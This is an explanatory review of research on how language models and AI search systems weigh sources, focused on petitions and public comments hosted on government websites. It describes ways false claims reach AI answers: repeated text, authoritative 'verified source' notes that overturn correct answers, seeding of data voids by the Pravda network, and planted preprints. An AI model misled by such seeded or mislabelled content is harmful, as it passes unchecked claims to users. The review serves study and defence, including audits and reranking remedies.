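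The models also favoured newspapers with a large circulation and users with many followers. Large numbers labelled as article IDs had no such effect, so the models were not just responding to big numbers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

Most of the effect sizes appear only in charts, but Schuster and colleagues give figures for one small model, Gemma-3-4B. A government source gained 29.6 points against a table with no source, but only 3.4 points against a social media user. For this model, having any named source mattered far more than having an official one.

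A careful reader would say that two unsupported birth dates cannot settle the question, so the team repeated the test with a third option, "Can't be answered". Eight of the 13 models gave this option a probability below 10% when neither table had a source, and none gave it more than 60%. Naming the sources made some models more likely to choose it and others less likely to. Eleven models still produced the same ranking of sources as before, so the ranking did not arise just because the original test forced a choice.

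Asking a model which source is more credible does not reliably reveal which one it favors when choosing between facts. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the two methods gave opposite results. A chatbot might therefore reply that petitions are poor evidence and still repeat a claim from one.

### Repetition can outweigh the label

Schuster and colleagues next set one government table against a social media claim with extra support, which they presented in three ways.

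| Support for the social media claim | Average change in preference | Which side did the models favour? |
|---|---|---|
| One table naming two users | 6 points | Government |
| Two identical tables from two users | 34 points | Social media |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30 points | Social media |

When the same user said the same thing twice, it swayed the models almost as much as when a second user said it. It can be reasonable to believe two independent witnesses over one official, but one user repeating a claim adds no evidence. Naming two users above a single table had little effect, so the models were evidently responding to the repeated text and not to the number of people behind it. The researchers compare this to the illusory truth effect, in which people judge a statement more accurate after seeing it again.

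This is a problem for health agencies, because a model could favor a myth repeated on several retrieved pages over an agency's correct statement. Repetition could also help a petition if a search system returned it along with a news story and a blog that quoted it. Mass comment campaigns produce many letters that repeat the same claims, but this would matter here only if the system retrieved several of them.

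Telling the models to assess the sources' credibility and ignore "simple repetition" reduced the problem, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. The team had more success with extra training. It made a copy of Gemma-3-4B, the "student", and trained it to imitate the original, the "teacher". The training minimised this quantity:

0.2 × (difference between student and teacher when neither sees a repeated table) + 0.8 × (difference between them when only the student sees one)

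The first part keeps the student's ordinary answers close to the teacher's. The second teaches the student to answer as it would without the repetition. The training examples used newspapers and private individuals as sources, while the test used government agencies and social media users, which were new to the student. The following results are in percentage points and come from combining the extra training with an instruction to consider credibility.

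| | Effect of repetition, before | After | Preference for government, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 45.9 | 9.6 | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Government against social media | 33.2 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 9.1 |

The method cut the effect of repetition by 79% in the first case and 78% in the second. The researchers tried it on only one small model, and they do not know whether it works with more realistic documents. The method is also designed to preserve the model's existing preferences, including any undue trust in official sources. It could help a model favor an agency's correct statement over a repeated myth, but it would do nothing about a myth that carried the agency's name.

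### What if the model already knows the answer?

Invented facts help isolate the effect of a label, but most fringe claims contradict something a model has learned. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, tested such contradictions with trivia questions. They first asked each question without a hint, then added a note that began "According to the verified source, the answer is" and gave a wrong answer. In seven of the eight models, this note overturned between 45% and 88% of the initially correct answers.

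For comparison, the user endorsed the same wrong answer in another prompt, saying, "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is", followed by that answer. The table shows the five models for which the paper gives complete figures. The last two columns come from a separate set of 1,024 questions, so they do not exactly match the first.

| Model | Correct answers overturned by the "verified source" | Change in wrong answers with the source's note | Change with the user's note |
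|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 87.5% | +79.6 points | +0.8 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 65.4% | +79.3 points | +20.8 points |
| Gemma-4-26B | 62.9% | +78.1 points | +15.2 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% | +34.5 points | −3.1 points |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.6% | −0.1 points | −1.4 points |

The source's note overturned 45% of correct answers in Qwen3.5-27B and 83% in both OLMo models. The user's note misled these three models nearly as much, a smaller difference than in most models.

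Three of the eight models, GPT-5.4, Grok-4.20 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, are commercial. Gemini-3.1-Pro hardly responded to either note. The researchers' software could read only about 77% of its answers, but they think the result is real because the same wording worked on every other model. The result shows that a confident label doesn't sway every capable model, but it doesn't explain why Gemini-3.1-Pro differs from the others.

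The wording of the note mattered too. In the five open-weight models, the hedged suggestion overturned the fewest answers and the "verified source" note overturned the most. All the notes named the same wrong answer, so the models were not simply repeating the last text they were given.

AI companies train their models not to agree with users just to please them, which may be why the user's note had little effect on GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20. That training might not protect a model against a bad source. Kumar and Chopra looked for patterns in the models' internal numbers that accompanied each kind of note, then removed one pattern at a time. In Qwen3.5, removing the source pattern cut agreement with wrong sources by 70 points and agreement with wrong users by 17. Removing the user pattern cut agreement with wrong sources by 11 points and agreement with wrong users by 42. Two other models also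 responded differently to the two removals, even though the patterns were mathematically very similar. In a fourth, OLMo-2, they could not separate the source's effect from that of the model's general role as an assistant.

However, "verified source" is a stronger endorsement than a government's name. It implies that somebody has checked the claim, which is not true of a typical petition or VAERS report. A model might treat a .gov address as a sign of verification, but this experiment did not test one. The 45% to 88% figures are therefore poor estimates of an official address's effect, and probably too high.

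### Do models care about credibility or only relevance?

An earlier study seems to show the opposite. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected web pages that gave conflicting answers to contentious questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed a model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no" and recorded which answer it gave. A paragraph's "win rate" was the share of these pairings in which the model gave the paragraph's answer.

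The researchers then edited the paragraphs. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective, changes that tend to impress people, either didn't help or made a paragraph less convincing to the models. Adding a line saying that the text was about the question raised a paragraph's win rate substantially. They concluded that models relied too much on relevance and largely ignored the signs of credibility that people look for.

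This does not contradict the newer results, because Wan and colleagues did not show the models web addresses, publication dates or page headings. One model's version of the dataset had 59 paragraphs from .gov sites, but the model could have recognised them only from the wording. The experiment tested whether credible-sounding text is more persuasive, and did not test the effect of a credible source name. The models included LLaMA-2, GPT-4 and an early version of Claude, which are several generations old.

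The source's name has usually mattered in studies that varied it. For *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) gave models three articles about each of 3,855 news events, one from a left-leaning outlet, one from a centrist outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the models' choices shifted with the names. Telling the models not to favour any outlet barely helped, and sometimes made the imbalance worse.

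Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, found a similar effect with opinions. They had four models, including Grok and OpenAI's o3-mini, assess 4,800 statements on social, political and health topics. The models largely agreed with one another when no source was named, but naming one biased their assessments. *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, by Dai, Cao and colleagues, reports that models cite left-leaning news outlets disproportionately.

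The newer evidence on style is harder to interpret. Mahmud Omar, Eyal Klang and colleagues tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts that contained false medical claims. Some claims came from social media, and others were single false recommendations that the team inserted into real hospital discharge notes. The models were more easily misled by the notes, with an error rate of 47%, according to HealthLeaders' *Mount Sinai study reveals AI’s 47% error rate with fake docs' notes* (2026). Klang concluded that "what matters is less whether a claim is correct than how it is written", as quoted in HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*.

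Style may not explain why this result seems to be the reverse of what Wan and colleagues found. A discharge note is also a different kind of document from a social media post, and its false sentence sits among true ones about a real patient. A model could be responding to any of these differences. None of these newer studies repeats Wan and colleagues' experiment, so it remains unclear whether relevance still outweighs a credible style in current models.

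If it does, models could find petitions more convincing. A petition's title often states its claim in one plain sentence, like the lines that Wan and colleagues added to make a paragraph more relevant. A health agency may discuss the same subject on a long page that never states the myth in those words.

### Can a host's address sway a model?

The closest evidence about hosts comes from a shopping study. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search the web and choose products, hotels or research papers. The models included two fairly recent commercial ones, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.7-Flash. The study identified each source by its web domain, and some of these sites, such as Amazon, carry offers from many outside sellers.

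The researchers took pairs of items that met the same requirements and swapped their sources, leaving the titles and descriptions unchanged. GPT-5.6-Luna chose the same product 27 points more often when it appeared to come from a site the model generally favoured than from one it generally avoided. The difference was 20 points for hotels and 14 for papers. For Gemini-3.7-Flash, it was 39 points for products and about 13 for papers.

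The address alone accounted for most of the effect of revealing the source. In another test, the team hid all information about the sources, then restored the addresses, and finally the names in the text. Restoring the addresses produced over 80% of the total change in nine of the 11 models the team reports on.

The model could choose an item from a favoured site over one that met more of the user's requirements. When it chose only one of two items, and the worse one came from a site it favoured and the better one from a site it avoided, it picked the worse one about two-thirds of the time. When the sites were swapped, it almost never picked the worse one.

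Song and colleagues also show how such a preference could arise. They trained models to choose the better of two products, each labelled with a made-up shop. One shop's label appeared on the better product 80% of the time. Afterwards, the models chose that shop's product 70% to 75% of the time even when the two were equally good. A model could learn a similar shortcut about government websites, since most of what agencies publish is more reliable than the average web page. An unchecked petition on a government website would then gain credibility, as the false definitions did in the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues.

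Missing information seems to strengthen the shortcut. When a user asked for a cheap product and the descriptions gave no price, models sometimes justified their choice by assuming that the favoured shop was cheap. Adding the same suitable price to both descriptions reduced the preference by 3 to 28 points, depending on the model. By analogy, a host's name might matter most when a petition gives no evidence for its claim. But choosing a product differs from accepting a medical claim, and the study did not test government websites.

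Seeing a page's text can also correct a model's misjudgment of the website hosting it. *AuthorityBench* (2026) reports that models overrate the authority of social media sites when they see only the web domain, apparently because the brands are familiar. Most models overrated these sites less when they also saw the page's text. Llama-3.1-8B's ratings, for example, went from an average of 1.53 points too high to 0.21 points too low. If a search system passes on enough of a petition's text, a model may likewise recognize that a member of the public wrote it.

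### Separating the host from the author

The experiment by Schuster and colleagues presents the civil registry as the source of the birth date, and preferring it to a stranger's word is sensible. A petition on a parliament's website has a private author and a government host, so its place in their ranking depends on which one the model goes by. If the model goes by the author, the petition belongs at the bottom with claims from other private individuals, and the ranking would help protect users from fringe claims. If it goes by the host, the petition belongs at the top, and the ranking could give fringe claims undue credibility.

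One result in the study by Khan and colleagues bears indirectly on this question. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small commercial model, preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service to other outlets 80% of the time when the label gave its name, but only 51% of the time when the label was its address on the social network X. Nearly all of the drop came from replacing the name with the account's handle, @apfactcheck, rather than from adding the network's address, since the handle alone scored 53%. The model may not have recognised the handle.

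A proper test would vary the host and the author independently. Researchers could reuse the invented facts from *Whose Facts Win?*, whose data and code are public. They would give one of the two tables each of the four labels below in turn, while the other table always carried the same newspaper's name. The figures below are made up to show what each explanation predicts, relative to a private person's blog post.

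| Label on the claim | If only the author counts | If only the host counts |
|---|---|---|
| Agency's statement on the agency's website | +6 points | +6 points |
| Private person's petition on the agency's website | 0 | +6 points |
| Agency's statement copied to a blog | +6 points | 0 |
| Private person's post on a blog | 0 | 0 |

The second row matters most because it has the same author and claim as the fourth, so any advantage it has over the fourth must come from the host. Testing all 7,440 pairs in both orders, with each of the four labels and without a label, would take 74,400 prompts per model, which is feasible because each answer is a single letter.

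A second stage would use realistic pages and claims that models already know something about. Each petition would appear once in full, with the petitioner's name and any disclaimer, and once as a short excerpt like one a search system might supply. The models would answer in their own words, and researchers would record whether each answer stated the claim as fact and whether it attributed the claim to the petitioner. Some petitions should be accurate, because otherwise a model that ignored every petition would get a perfect score.

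Nobody appears to have published this test. Existing methods also tend to hide the distinction because they treat a whole web domain as one source. Under Song and colleagues' definition, a petition on petitions.whitehouse.gov and a presidential statement on the main White House site have the same source. Even *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026), which sorts websites by whether outsiders can publish on them, gives each subdomain the same rating as its parent site.

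## What do audits of AI search show about the official sources it cites?

In one large test, government websites were among the main sources that AI search systems cited. The test sorted sources by web address, so it does not show how many of the cited pages were petitions, public comments or other text written by outsiders. The documented failures on official sites mostly involve pages that governments wrote themselves and then neglected, or statements that a chatbot credited to the wrong public body.

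### How a citation audit works

A citation audit puts set questions to AI search systems and classifies the sources they cite. It usually takes five steps:

1. Choose the questions, either from real users or to cover a subject evenly.
2. Put every question to every system, with the same settings and no earlier conversation.
3. Collect the web addresses in the answers.
4. Sort the addresses into types, such as news, government and research.
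5. Count how often each type appears.

The fourth step requires the most judgement. Software can sort thousands of addresses in seconds with a rule such as "anything ending in .gov is a government source", whereas reading the pages could take weeks. But the rule only identifies who hosts a page, and someone else may have written it.

The website of the US Department of Health and Human Services carries a complaint by Larson (2025), who says she has a doctorate in pharmacology and toxicology and over 13 years of research experience. Larson demands the removal of the CDC's page on vaccines and autism. An audit that classified sources by web address would count both the complaint and the CDC page as government sources, although they contradict each other. Larson also quotes the CDC's statements before attacking them, so a search system that picked out a few lines of the complaint could mislead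 readers in either direction.

In this case, the outsider is closer to the scientific consensus than the agency is. KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty* (2025) describes as false the CDC's new statement that a link between vaccines and autism cannot be ruled out. Auditors therefore can't count every government-hosted submission as an error. They have to record who wrote the page and, separately, whether the claim is right.

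The number that matters here is a product of two others:

share of citations that are submissions = share that go to government sites × share of those pages that outsiders wrote

If 15% of citations went to government sites and outsiders wrote 4% of the pages cited there, these outside submissions would make up 0.6% of all citations. If each answer cited six sources, about 3.5% of answers would include at least one submission. These figures are invented, but they show that a rare type of source can still appear in a noticeable share of answers. An audit of web addresses can measure how many citations go to government sites, but not how many of the cited pages outsiders wrote. It also misses official documents on private sites, such as the patents on patents.google.com.

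Auditors could estimate the share of government citations that lead to material written by outsiders by checking a random sample. If they read 300 and found none by an outsider, the true share would very probably be below 1%.

### Government sites in political fact-checks

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on claims that PolitiFact had checked since 2007. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six verdicts, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or answer that they lacked the information. Four of the models could search the web, and the team tested these on about 6,100 claims.

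The two Google models with web search almost never gave a link, so the findings about citations come from two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which are now old. The GPT-4o versions cited at least one page in 63% and 64% of their answers. They cited fact-checking sites most often, then news outlets, then government websites. They cited Wikipedia, universities and research organisations much less often as categories, though Wikipedia, senate.gov and cdc.gov were among the most cited individual sites.

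The choice of questions partly explains this ranking. PolitiFact had already published an article about every claim, and 44% of one model's answers and 46% of the other's linked to that exact article. On a subject that no fact-checker has covered, fact-checking sites would drop out of the ranking and government sites might supply a larger share of the citations.

The third-place ranking also shows little about who wrote the cited pages. DeVerna and colleagues counted a site as government if its address ended in .gov or .mil or matched the pattern of a known agency. But senate.gov carries senators' press releases and the written testimony of committee witnesses, and the CDC's search tool for VAERS reports has a cdc.gov address. A fact-check of a senator's claim could even cite a page from that senator's own office. The team found that the cited sources generally had high reliability ratings,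 but those ratings come from NewsGuard, which rates whole sites rather than individual pages.

In the study, web search made the two GPT-4o models more accurate, raising the macro F1 score by 0.50 for the larger model and 0.35 for the smaller one. Macro F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is the average of a model's scores on the six verdicts. The score for each verdict combines how often the model was right when it chose that verdict with the share of the claims deserving that verdict that it correctly identified.

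Giving the same models six summaries from a database of PolitiFact articles added another 0.16 and 0.24. However, the database included the article about nearly every test claim, with PolitiFact's verdict at the end, and it returned the right summary 98% of the time. The result therefore shows that models can use a good source when they are given one, but it is much weaker evidence that they can recognise one.

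### An audit that looked at individual pages

Reviewers in Iceland judged the cited pages themselves, and one of their findings closely resembles the problem with petitions. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) studies Evrópuvefur, a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union. The Icelandic government funds the service but does not control what it publishes. Iceland was about to hold a referendum on reopening talks to join the EU, and the researchers wanted to test an AI version of the service before the public used it.

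Researchers generated 287 questions about the debate and had Google's Gemini models answer each one twice, once drawing only on about 670 articles that experts had written for the service and once using a search of the open web. The five reviewers, whom the study calls experts, were university students in the social sciences chosen for their knowledge of European affairs. They assessed 449 of the 574 answers and could flag a cited web page as untrustworthy or irrelevant.

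The reviewers flagged at least one source in 65 of the 187 web-search answers they assessed, or 35%. Those answers contained 1,088 citations to 442 different pages, and the reviewers made 110 flags, which is about 10% of citations or 25% of pages. An audit's headline percentage therefore depends on whether it counts answers, citations or pages.

Vísir, a mainstream Icelandic news site, received eight flags, some of them for off-topic articles. Every page on the site that a reviewer called untrustworthy was an opinion piece by a member of the public. The site keeps these pieces in a clearly separate section, and the model cited them even though it was instructed to avoid opinion columns. A rating of the whole site would have missed this problem, since 61% of Icelanders consider Vísir politically independent.

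The Vísir case is direct evidence that an AI search system can cite an outsider's unchecked opinion from a reputable host, although Vísir is not a government website and there were only eight flags. A system that can fail to distinguish a newspaper's reporting from its readers' contributions could plausibly do the same with a parliament's reports and petitions.

A reader would have had trouble noticing the problem. Web answers with a flagged source stayed on topic and read about as well as the others, with no statistically significant difference. The reviewers considered only 47% of the answers with a flagged source publishable with minor edits, compared with 81% of the rest, but they had already seen the sources.

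Answers based on the service's own articles had a flagged source only 6% of the time. This comparison is unfair to web search, because reviewers could flag the service's articles only for being out of date. The articles also dated from 2011 to 2013 and often didn't cover the current debate. Reviewers judged that answers based on them addressed the question 48.5% of the time, compared with 91.5% for web search. When the articles were inadequate, the model usually responded that it lacked the information, which is a reasonable failure for a public service.

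The flags are also individual opinions, and two reviewers independently flagged a source in only six answers. Einarsson and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers might seem to favour the EU, and the broadcaster flagged most often openly opposes it. The researchers asked the reviewers to ignore the politics of an answer, but some flags may still reflect disagreement with the source.

The share of government citations in one audit might not hold for the same product a week later, because small changes to a test may greatly change which sources the system cites. In the main test, the system never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. The same questions were also run a few days apart with the same model, the same search tool and nearly the same instructions, but with citations in a fixed format. In those runs, the system cited RÚV 50 times with a list of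 trusted sites in the instructions and 50 times without it.

The list of trusted sites modestly raised the share of citations that went to listed sites, from 12% to 21%. About four in five citations still went elsewhere, which shows that asking a model to prefer certain sites is very different from restricting it to them. The other sources weren't necessarily bad.

Other audits check whether citations are correct. Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar found in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025) that eight AI search tools cited news articles wrongly in most tests. Newer systems make this mistake less often, but even a correct citation can send readers to a page that nobody checked.

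### An outdated page on GOV.UK

When someone asked how much it costs to set up a UK charity, Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, gave the fees as £40 by post or £13 online. Since 1 February 2026, incorporating a company has cost £124 by post and £100 online. In *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT*, a post on the Department for Business and Trade's blog, department employees Di Tunno and Starr (2026) traced the mistake to an old page on GOV.UK, the British government's main website.

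The government's main page on registering a company had the correct fees, but Google's system used a page that nobody maintained or read, apparently because it mentioned charities. Both pages were on GOV.UK, so the host's reputation cannot explain the choice. The system probably used the unmaintained page because its wording matched the question more closely. This fits Wan and colleagues' finding that relevance to the question mattered more than signs of credibility in the text.

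The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, also tested chatbots on questions about public services. It found their answers highly inconsistent and recommends that models prioritise official sources such as GOV.UK. That advice makes sense when the alternative is an unreliable website, but it would not have corrected the charity fees.

Di Tunno and Starr argue that AI has made forgotten pages more dangerous, because hardly anyone used to find them, but an AI system looks for whatever page best fits a narrow question. Their department found 150 pages of guidance that had no current owner, had not been updated in five years, and had fewer than 11 views in that time. GOV.UK had about 700,000 pages in February 2024, but these 150 are only those that met one department's strict criteria, so they don't show how many outdated pages the whole site has.

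In a reply to a reader, Di Tunno adds that chatbots take figures from old press releases after the main guidance has changed. A press release is dated and was accurate when it came out, but a chatbot can drop the date when it reduces the page to one number.

The government did write the outdated pages, so this is not credibility laundering. But the case shows that an AI system can use a page that has received little attention. A petition that no newspaper has covered and few people have signed could be the closest match to an unusual question, as the old charity page was.

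### Statements from the wrong public body

AI systems can also take a statement from a real public body and credit it to another. In Route Fifty's *When AI explains local government, authority gets blurred*, David Rau, who works in public-sector communication, describes three patterns in AI summaries of local government:

- They credit a state agency with rules that a county makes or administers.
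- They credit a mayor or county executive with guidance from a health or police department.
- In an emergency, they repeat older, general advice instead of the latest local update.

Rau suggests that AI systems favour sources that are widely cited and broadly applicable, and a county's instructions are usually neither. As a result, residents may complain to the wrong office or blame officials for statements those officials never made.

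These observations are plausible, but Rau gives no counts or specific cases, so they can't show how common the mistakes are. Marin County, California, has begun to assess how often AI tools cite official county pages instead of secondary sites, according to Governing, a magazine about state and local government. That should produce better evidence, but counting official citations would not show whether the AI tools named the right office.

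A chatbot that confuses two public bodies might also confuse a public body with a private person who wrote to it. The second mistake is more serious because a resident who takes a stranger's comment for an agency's statement misses the only sign that nobody checked the comment. If the chatbot instead attributes a county's rule to the state, the resident still knows that a government issued the rule.

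### Is scarce competition more important than official standing?

A chatbot might repeat a fringe claim simply because it can find little else on the subject. Microsoft researchers call a topic a "data void" when the available information on it is very limited, missing or seriously flawed. If data voids explain most failures, chatbots should repeat a claim from an obscure website about as often as the same claim from an official one, as long as both are easy to find.

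The best-known evidence for this explanation is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites run from Moscow that republish false claims from Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources. The sites publish tens of thousands of articles a week, apparently more for search engines and AI systems than for human readers. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) reports that when NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on the network's false claims in March 2025, they repeated the claims as fact a third of the time, often with links to the network's articles. Sadeghi is an editor at NewsGuard, which sells AI companies a product to guard against such claims.

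The chatbots did much better on subjects with plenty of good reporting. When NewsGuard asked about the massacre of civilians in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, every chatbot except DeepSeek's identified it as a Russian atrocity. But several repeated a story that a Danish F-16 instructor called Jepp Hansen had died in a Russian strike. The Danish military has no such instructor, but there was almost nothing online about the name to contradict the story.

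Blocking the network's websites might not have stopped chatbots from repeating the claims. By May 2025, some chatbots no longer cited the Pravda sites but still repeated Russian disinformation, with links to other unreliable sources. How widely a claim had spread evidently mattered more than which site hosted it.

Einarsson and colleagues mention an even simpler case. A journalist put an invented claim on a personal web page, a kind of site with almost no official standing, and mainstream AI assistants repeated the claim within a day.

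"Bixonimania" is harder to interpret. It is an invented disease that someone planted in preprints, which are papers posted online before other scientists have reviewed them, and chatbots then repeated it. The preprints' resemblance to ordinary research may have contributed, but the chatbots might also have repeated the same text from a blog, because there were no genuine medical papers about the disease to compete with it.

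| Claim | Where it appeared | Accurate competing text | What AI systems did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia was not responsible for Bucha | Kremlin statements | A great deal | All but one chatbot rejected it |
| A Danish instructor died in Ukraine | Russian state media | Almost none | Several chatbots repeated it |
| Bixonimania is a disease | Preprints | None about the disease itself | Chatbots repeated it |
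| Registration costs £40 or £13 | An old GOV.UK page | The current GOV.UK page | Google's AI Overview repeated it |

The first three rows fit the idea of data voids well. The last fits less well because the correct fees were on the same website, though few pages may have connected them with charities. A data void can therefore depend on how a question is worded, and someone can create one, even on a subject that experts have covered thoroughly, by inventing a new phrase for an old myth.

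NewsGuard chose claims that it already knew to be false and in circulation, so its figure of a third is not the error rate in everyday use. The chatbots it tested are also more than a year old. The comparison between Bucha and the Danish instructor is not a controlled experiment, since models had probably learned a lot about Bucha in training. But Einarsson and colleagues report that a later study by Alyukov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. That study attributed chatbots' citations of the Pravda network more to niche questions with little reliable coverage than to large-scale poisoning.

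These cases show that a false claim can reach an AI answer without an official host, though an official host may still make a difference. Laboratory tests suggest that a government label can influence a model's choice between conflicting sources, but in a data void there are no conflicting sources to choose between. Official status may therefore matter most when a search returns some competing text but not an overwhelming amount. A petition on a neglected subject could benefit from both the data void and its official host, and a citation audit alone could not separate the two effects.

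### America.gov

On 29 September 2026 the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot that answers questions about federal information and services. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs it, a White House design team built it, and it uses Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok (Scribner, 2026, *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website*). It draws on more than 29,000 official sources. For now it only provides information, but the government plans to let people complete forms and renewals through it from 2027 (Oberoi, 2026, *The US government now has an AI chatbot*).

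According to America.gov's description of itself, "every answer comes from official government websites". This rule concerns where material is hosted, so read literally, it would admit Larson's complaint, the VAERS reports, the studies that clinics describe on ClinicalTrials.gov and the public comments on Regulations.gov, which the GSA also runs. Neither Scribner nor Oberoi explains whether the system leaves out such material, labels it or treats it as the agency's own. There does not seem to be a documented case of America.gov repeating a claim from a submission.

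Britain's equivalent, GOV.UK Chat, has a narrower rule. It uses only the guidance on GOV.UK, according to *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025). Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* puts that at about 80,000 of the site's 700,000 pages. Choosing pages by type should exclude most text by outsiders, along with the old press releases that have misled other chatbots. It might still let in outdated guidance, since the 150 neglected pages that the business department found were all meant to give current information.

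A chatbot that relies on official sources can repeat their errors. Céline Gounder, a physician and medical correspondent for CBS News, asked America.gov 37 questions about vaccines, autism and other health topics. *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (Gounder, 2026) reports that the chatbot got some right and some wrong, and that its health answers cite agencies under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., including the CDC. If it relied on the CDC's current page about autism, it could repeat a claim that most experts reject while correctly attributing it to the CDC.

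Official records can also contradict the officials in charge of them. On its first day, the US government's AI chatbot, America.gov, contradicted President Trump by answering that Joe Biden had won the 2020 election and that federal assessments had not found enough fraud to change the result. A day later it declined to discuss past elections but still rejected Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether the administration had changed the chatbot's settings.

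Senator Adam Schiff shared a screenshot of the Biden answer with the comment "Finally, a straight answer from someone in the Trump administration". He was presumably joking, but the joke works because the answer appeared under the government's name, even though software wrote it. Someone could use a screenshot of a mistaken answer in the same way, and with America.gov the government would host both the chatbot and its sources.

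Anyone could test America.gov's chatbot by asking how many comments the federal grant rules received. The GSA left an inflated total of 496,606 uncorrected on Regulations.gov. If the chatbot gave that number, it would be using an official source, as promised, but its answer would be about three times too high.

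## What can dataset builders, search systems and agencies do about it?

The most promising remedy is to record who wrote each text, and what the hosting site checked, while that information still exists. Dataset builders can label pages by author, search systems can rank and cite them by author, and agencies can publish this information in machine-readable form. Researchers have tested a few of these measures in small experiments, but apparently never on petitions or public comments. None of them helps when an agency itself makes a doubtful claim, as the CDC did on its page about vaccines and autism in November 2025.

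### Labelling pages by author

A ".gov" rule gives every page on a government website the same label. A path-level rule also uses the rest of the address, so it can separate an agency's own pages from pages that outsiders wrote.

| Address begins with | ".gov" rule | Path-level rule |
|---|---|---|
| petitions.whitehouse.gov/petition/ | Government | A petitioner wrote it, and nobody checked its accuracy |
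| petitions.whitehouse.gov/response/ | Government | The White House wrote it |
| vaers.hhs.gov/data/ | Government | Anyone may have written the reports, and they do not establish a cause |
| vaers.hhs.gov/about | Government | The agencies wrote it |

Someone has to study each website to write these rules. This is manageable for the largest collections, such as patents and company filings, where nearly every document has the same kind of author. Regulations.gov already files public submissions separately from rules and notices, so a builder who downloads them in bulk could keep the distinction with almost no extra work.

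Rules based on URL paths fail when a single page contains text by different authors. The UK Parliament prints its reasons for rejecting a petition below the petition itself, so a single label would be wrong for part of the page. The dataset builder would need to label each passage and, when splitting a long document for training, repeat the label at the start of each piece.

A language model could label the pages that no rule covers. The builder would not have to process the whole web, because Common Crawl's October 2026 archive has only about 9.5 million pages from US government and military addresses. But the model could also flag many official pages by mistake. Suppose outsiders wrote 400 of 10,000 government pages, and the model flags 90% of those 400 but also 5% of the agencies' own pages. It would flag 360 of the outsiders' pages and 480 agency pages. Deleting every flagged page would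 remove more official text than outside text, which is a reason to give flagged pages less weight instead.

Better software for recognising government websites would not solve the problem. In *LLM-Based Website Classification for Targeted Web Measurements*, Bozzolan, Calzavara and Cazzaro (2026) define a governmental website as one that a government body, or an organisation it owns or largely controls, creates and maintains, mainly to provide services. When they checked 200 sites from an earlier dataset, this definition fitted 92%, while the dataset's own, narrower definition fitted 69%. Their definition can cover official sites that a ".gov" rule misses, such as German ones ending in .de. But it describes who runs a site, so a ministry's guidance and a stranger's petition on government-run sites still get the same label.

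Once pages have author labels, a builder could leave out submissions, repeat them less often, or show the model the label during training. Showing the label might help because, in the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, false definitions gained credibility from sharing a tag with mostly true ones. A separate tag for petitions could keep them from gaining credibility from agencies' more accurate pages, but nobody seems to have trained a model on real government pages labelled by author.

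### Retrieval that weighs credibility

Search systems can act sooner than dataset builders, because they can change how they rank pages without retraining a model. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a simple way to do so:

score = similarity to the question × weight for the type of source

The researchers gave peer-reviewed research a weight of 0.95, government sources 0.90, established news 0.75, blogs 0.50, user-generated text 0.40 and AI-generated text 0.30. They chose these weights by judgement and did not derive them from data.

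The test collection had 120 health documents, including ten that the researchers wrote to be misleading. For each of ten questions, the system found the 15 most similar documents, applied the weights and kept the best five. With the weights, misleading documents took 14 of the 50 places, compared with 16 without them. The results improved for four questions, got worse for two and stayed the same for four.

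The share of results that were on topic rose much more, from 48% to 72%. The weights don't depend on a document's topic, so this share probably rose because the on-topic documents in this collection tended to come from the favoured types of source. The experiment used ten questions and no significance test, so it shows that the method can work as intended but not how well it would work on the web.

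The method also depends on correct labels. The researchers warn that an adversary could give misleading text a high-reliability label, and in their tests such documents were harder to suppress. If the system labelled pages by host, a petitioner could get that label without cheating. The similarities below are invented, but the weights come from the experiment.

| Document | Similarity | Score if labelled by host | Score if labelled by author |
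|---|---|---|---|
| Petition on a government website | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| Health agency's guidance | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Newspaper report | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Without credibility weights, the petition ranks first because it matches the question best. If the system labels it by host, it stays first and its lead over the newspaper grows. It falls to last only if the system labels it by author. Weighting by credibility could therefore make the problem worse unless someone fixes the labels first.

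Feedback can make the same mistake worse. In an optional part of the experiment, the system raised a source type's weight whenever its documents proved relevant. The weight for government sources rose from 0.90 to 0.995 after ten questions, though the researchers simulated perfect feedback, which a real system would not have. If petitions counted as government sources, every useful agency page would raise the petitions' scores too.

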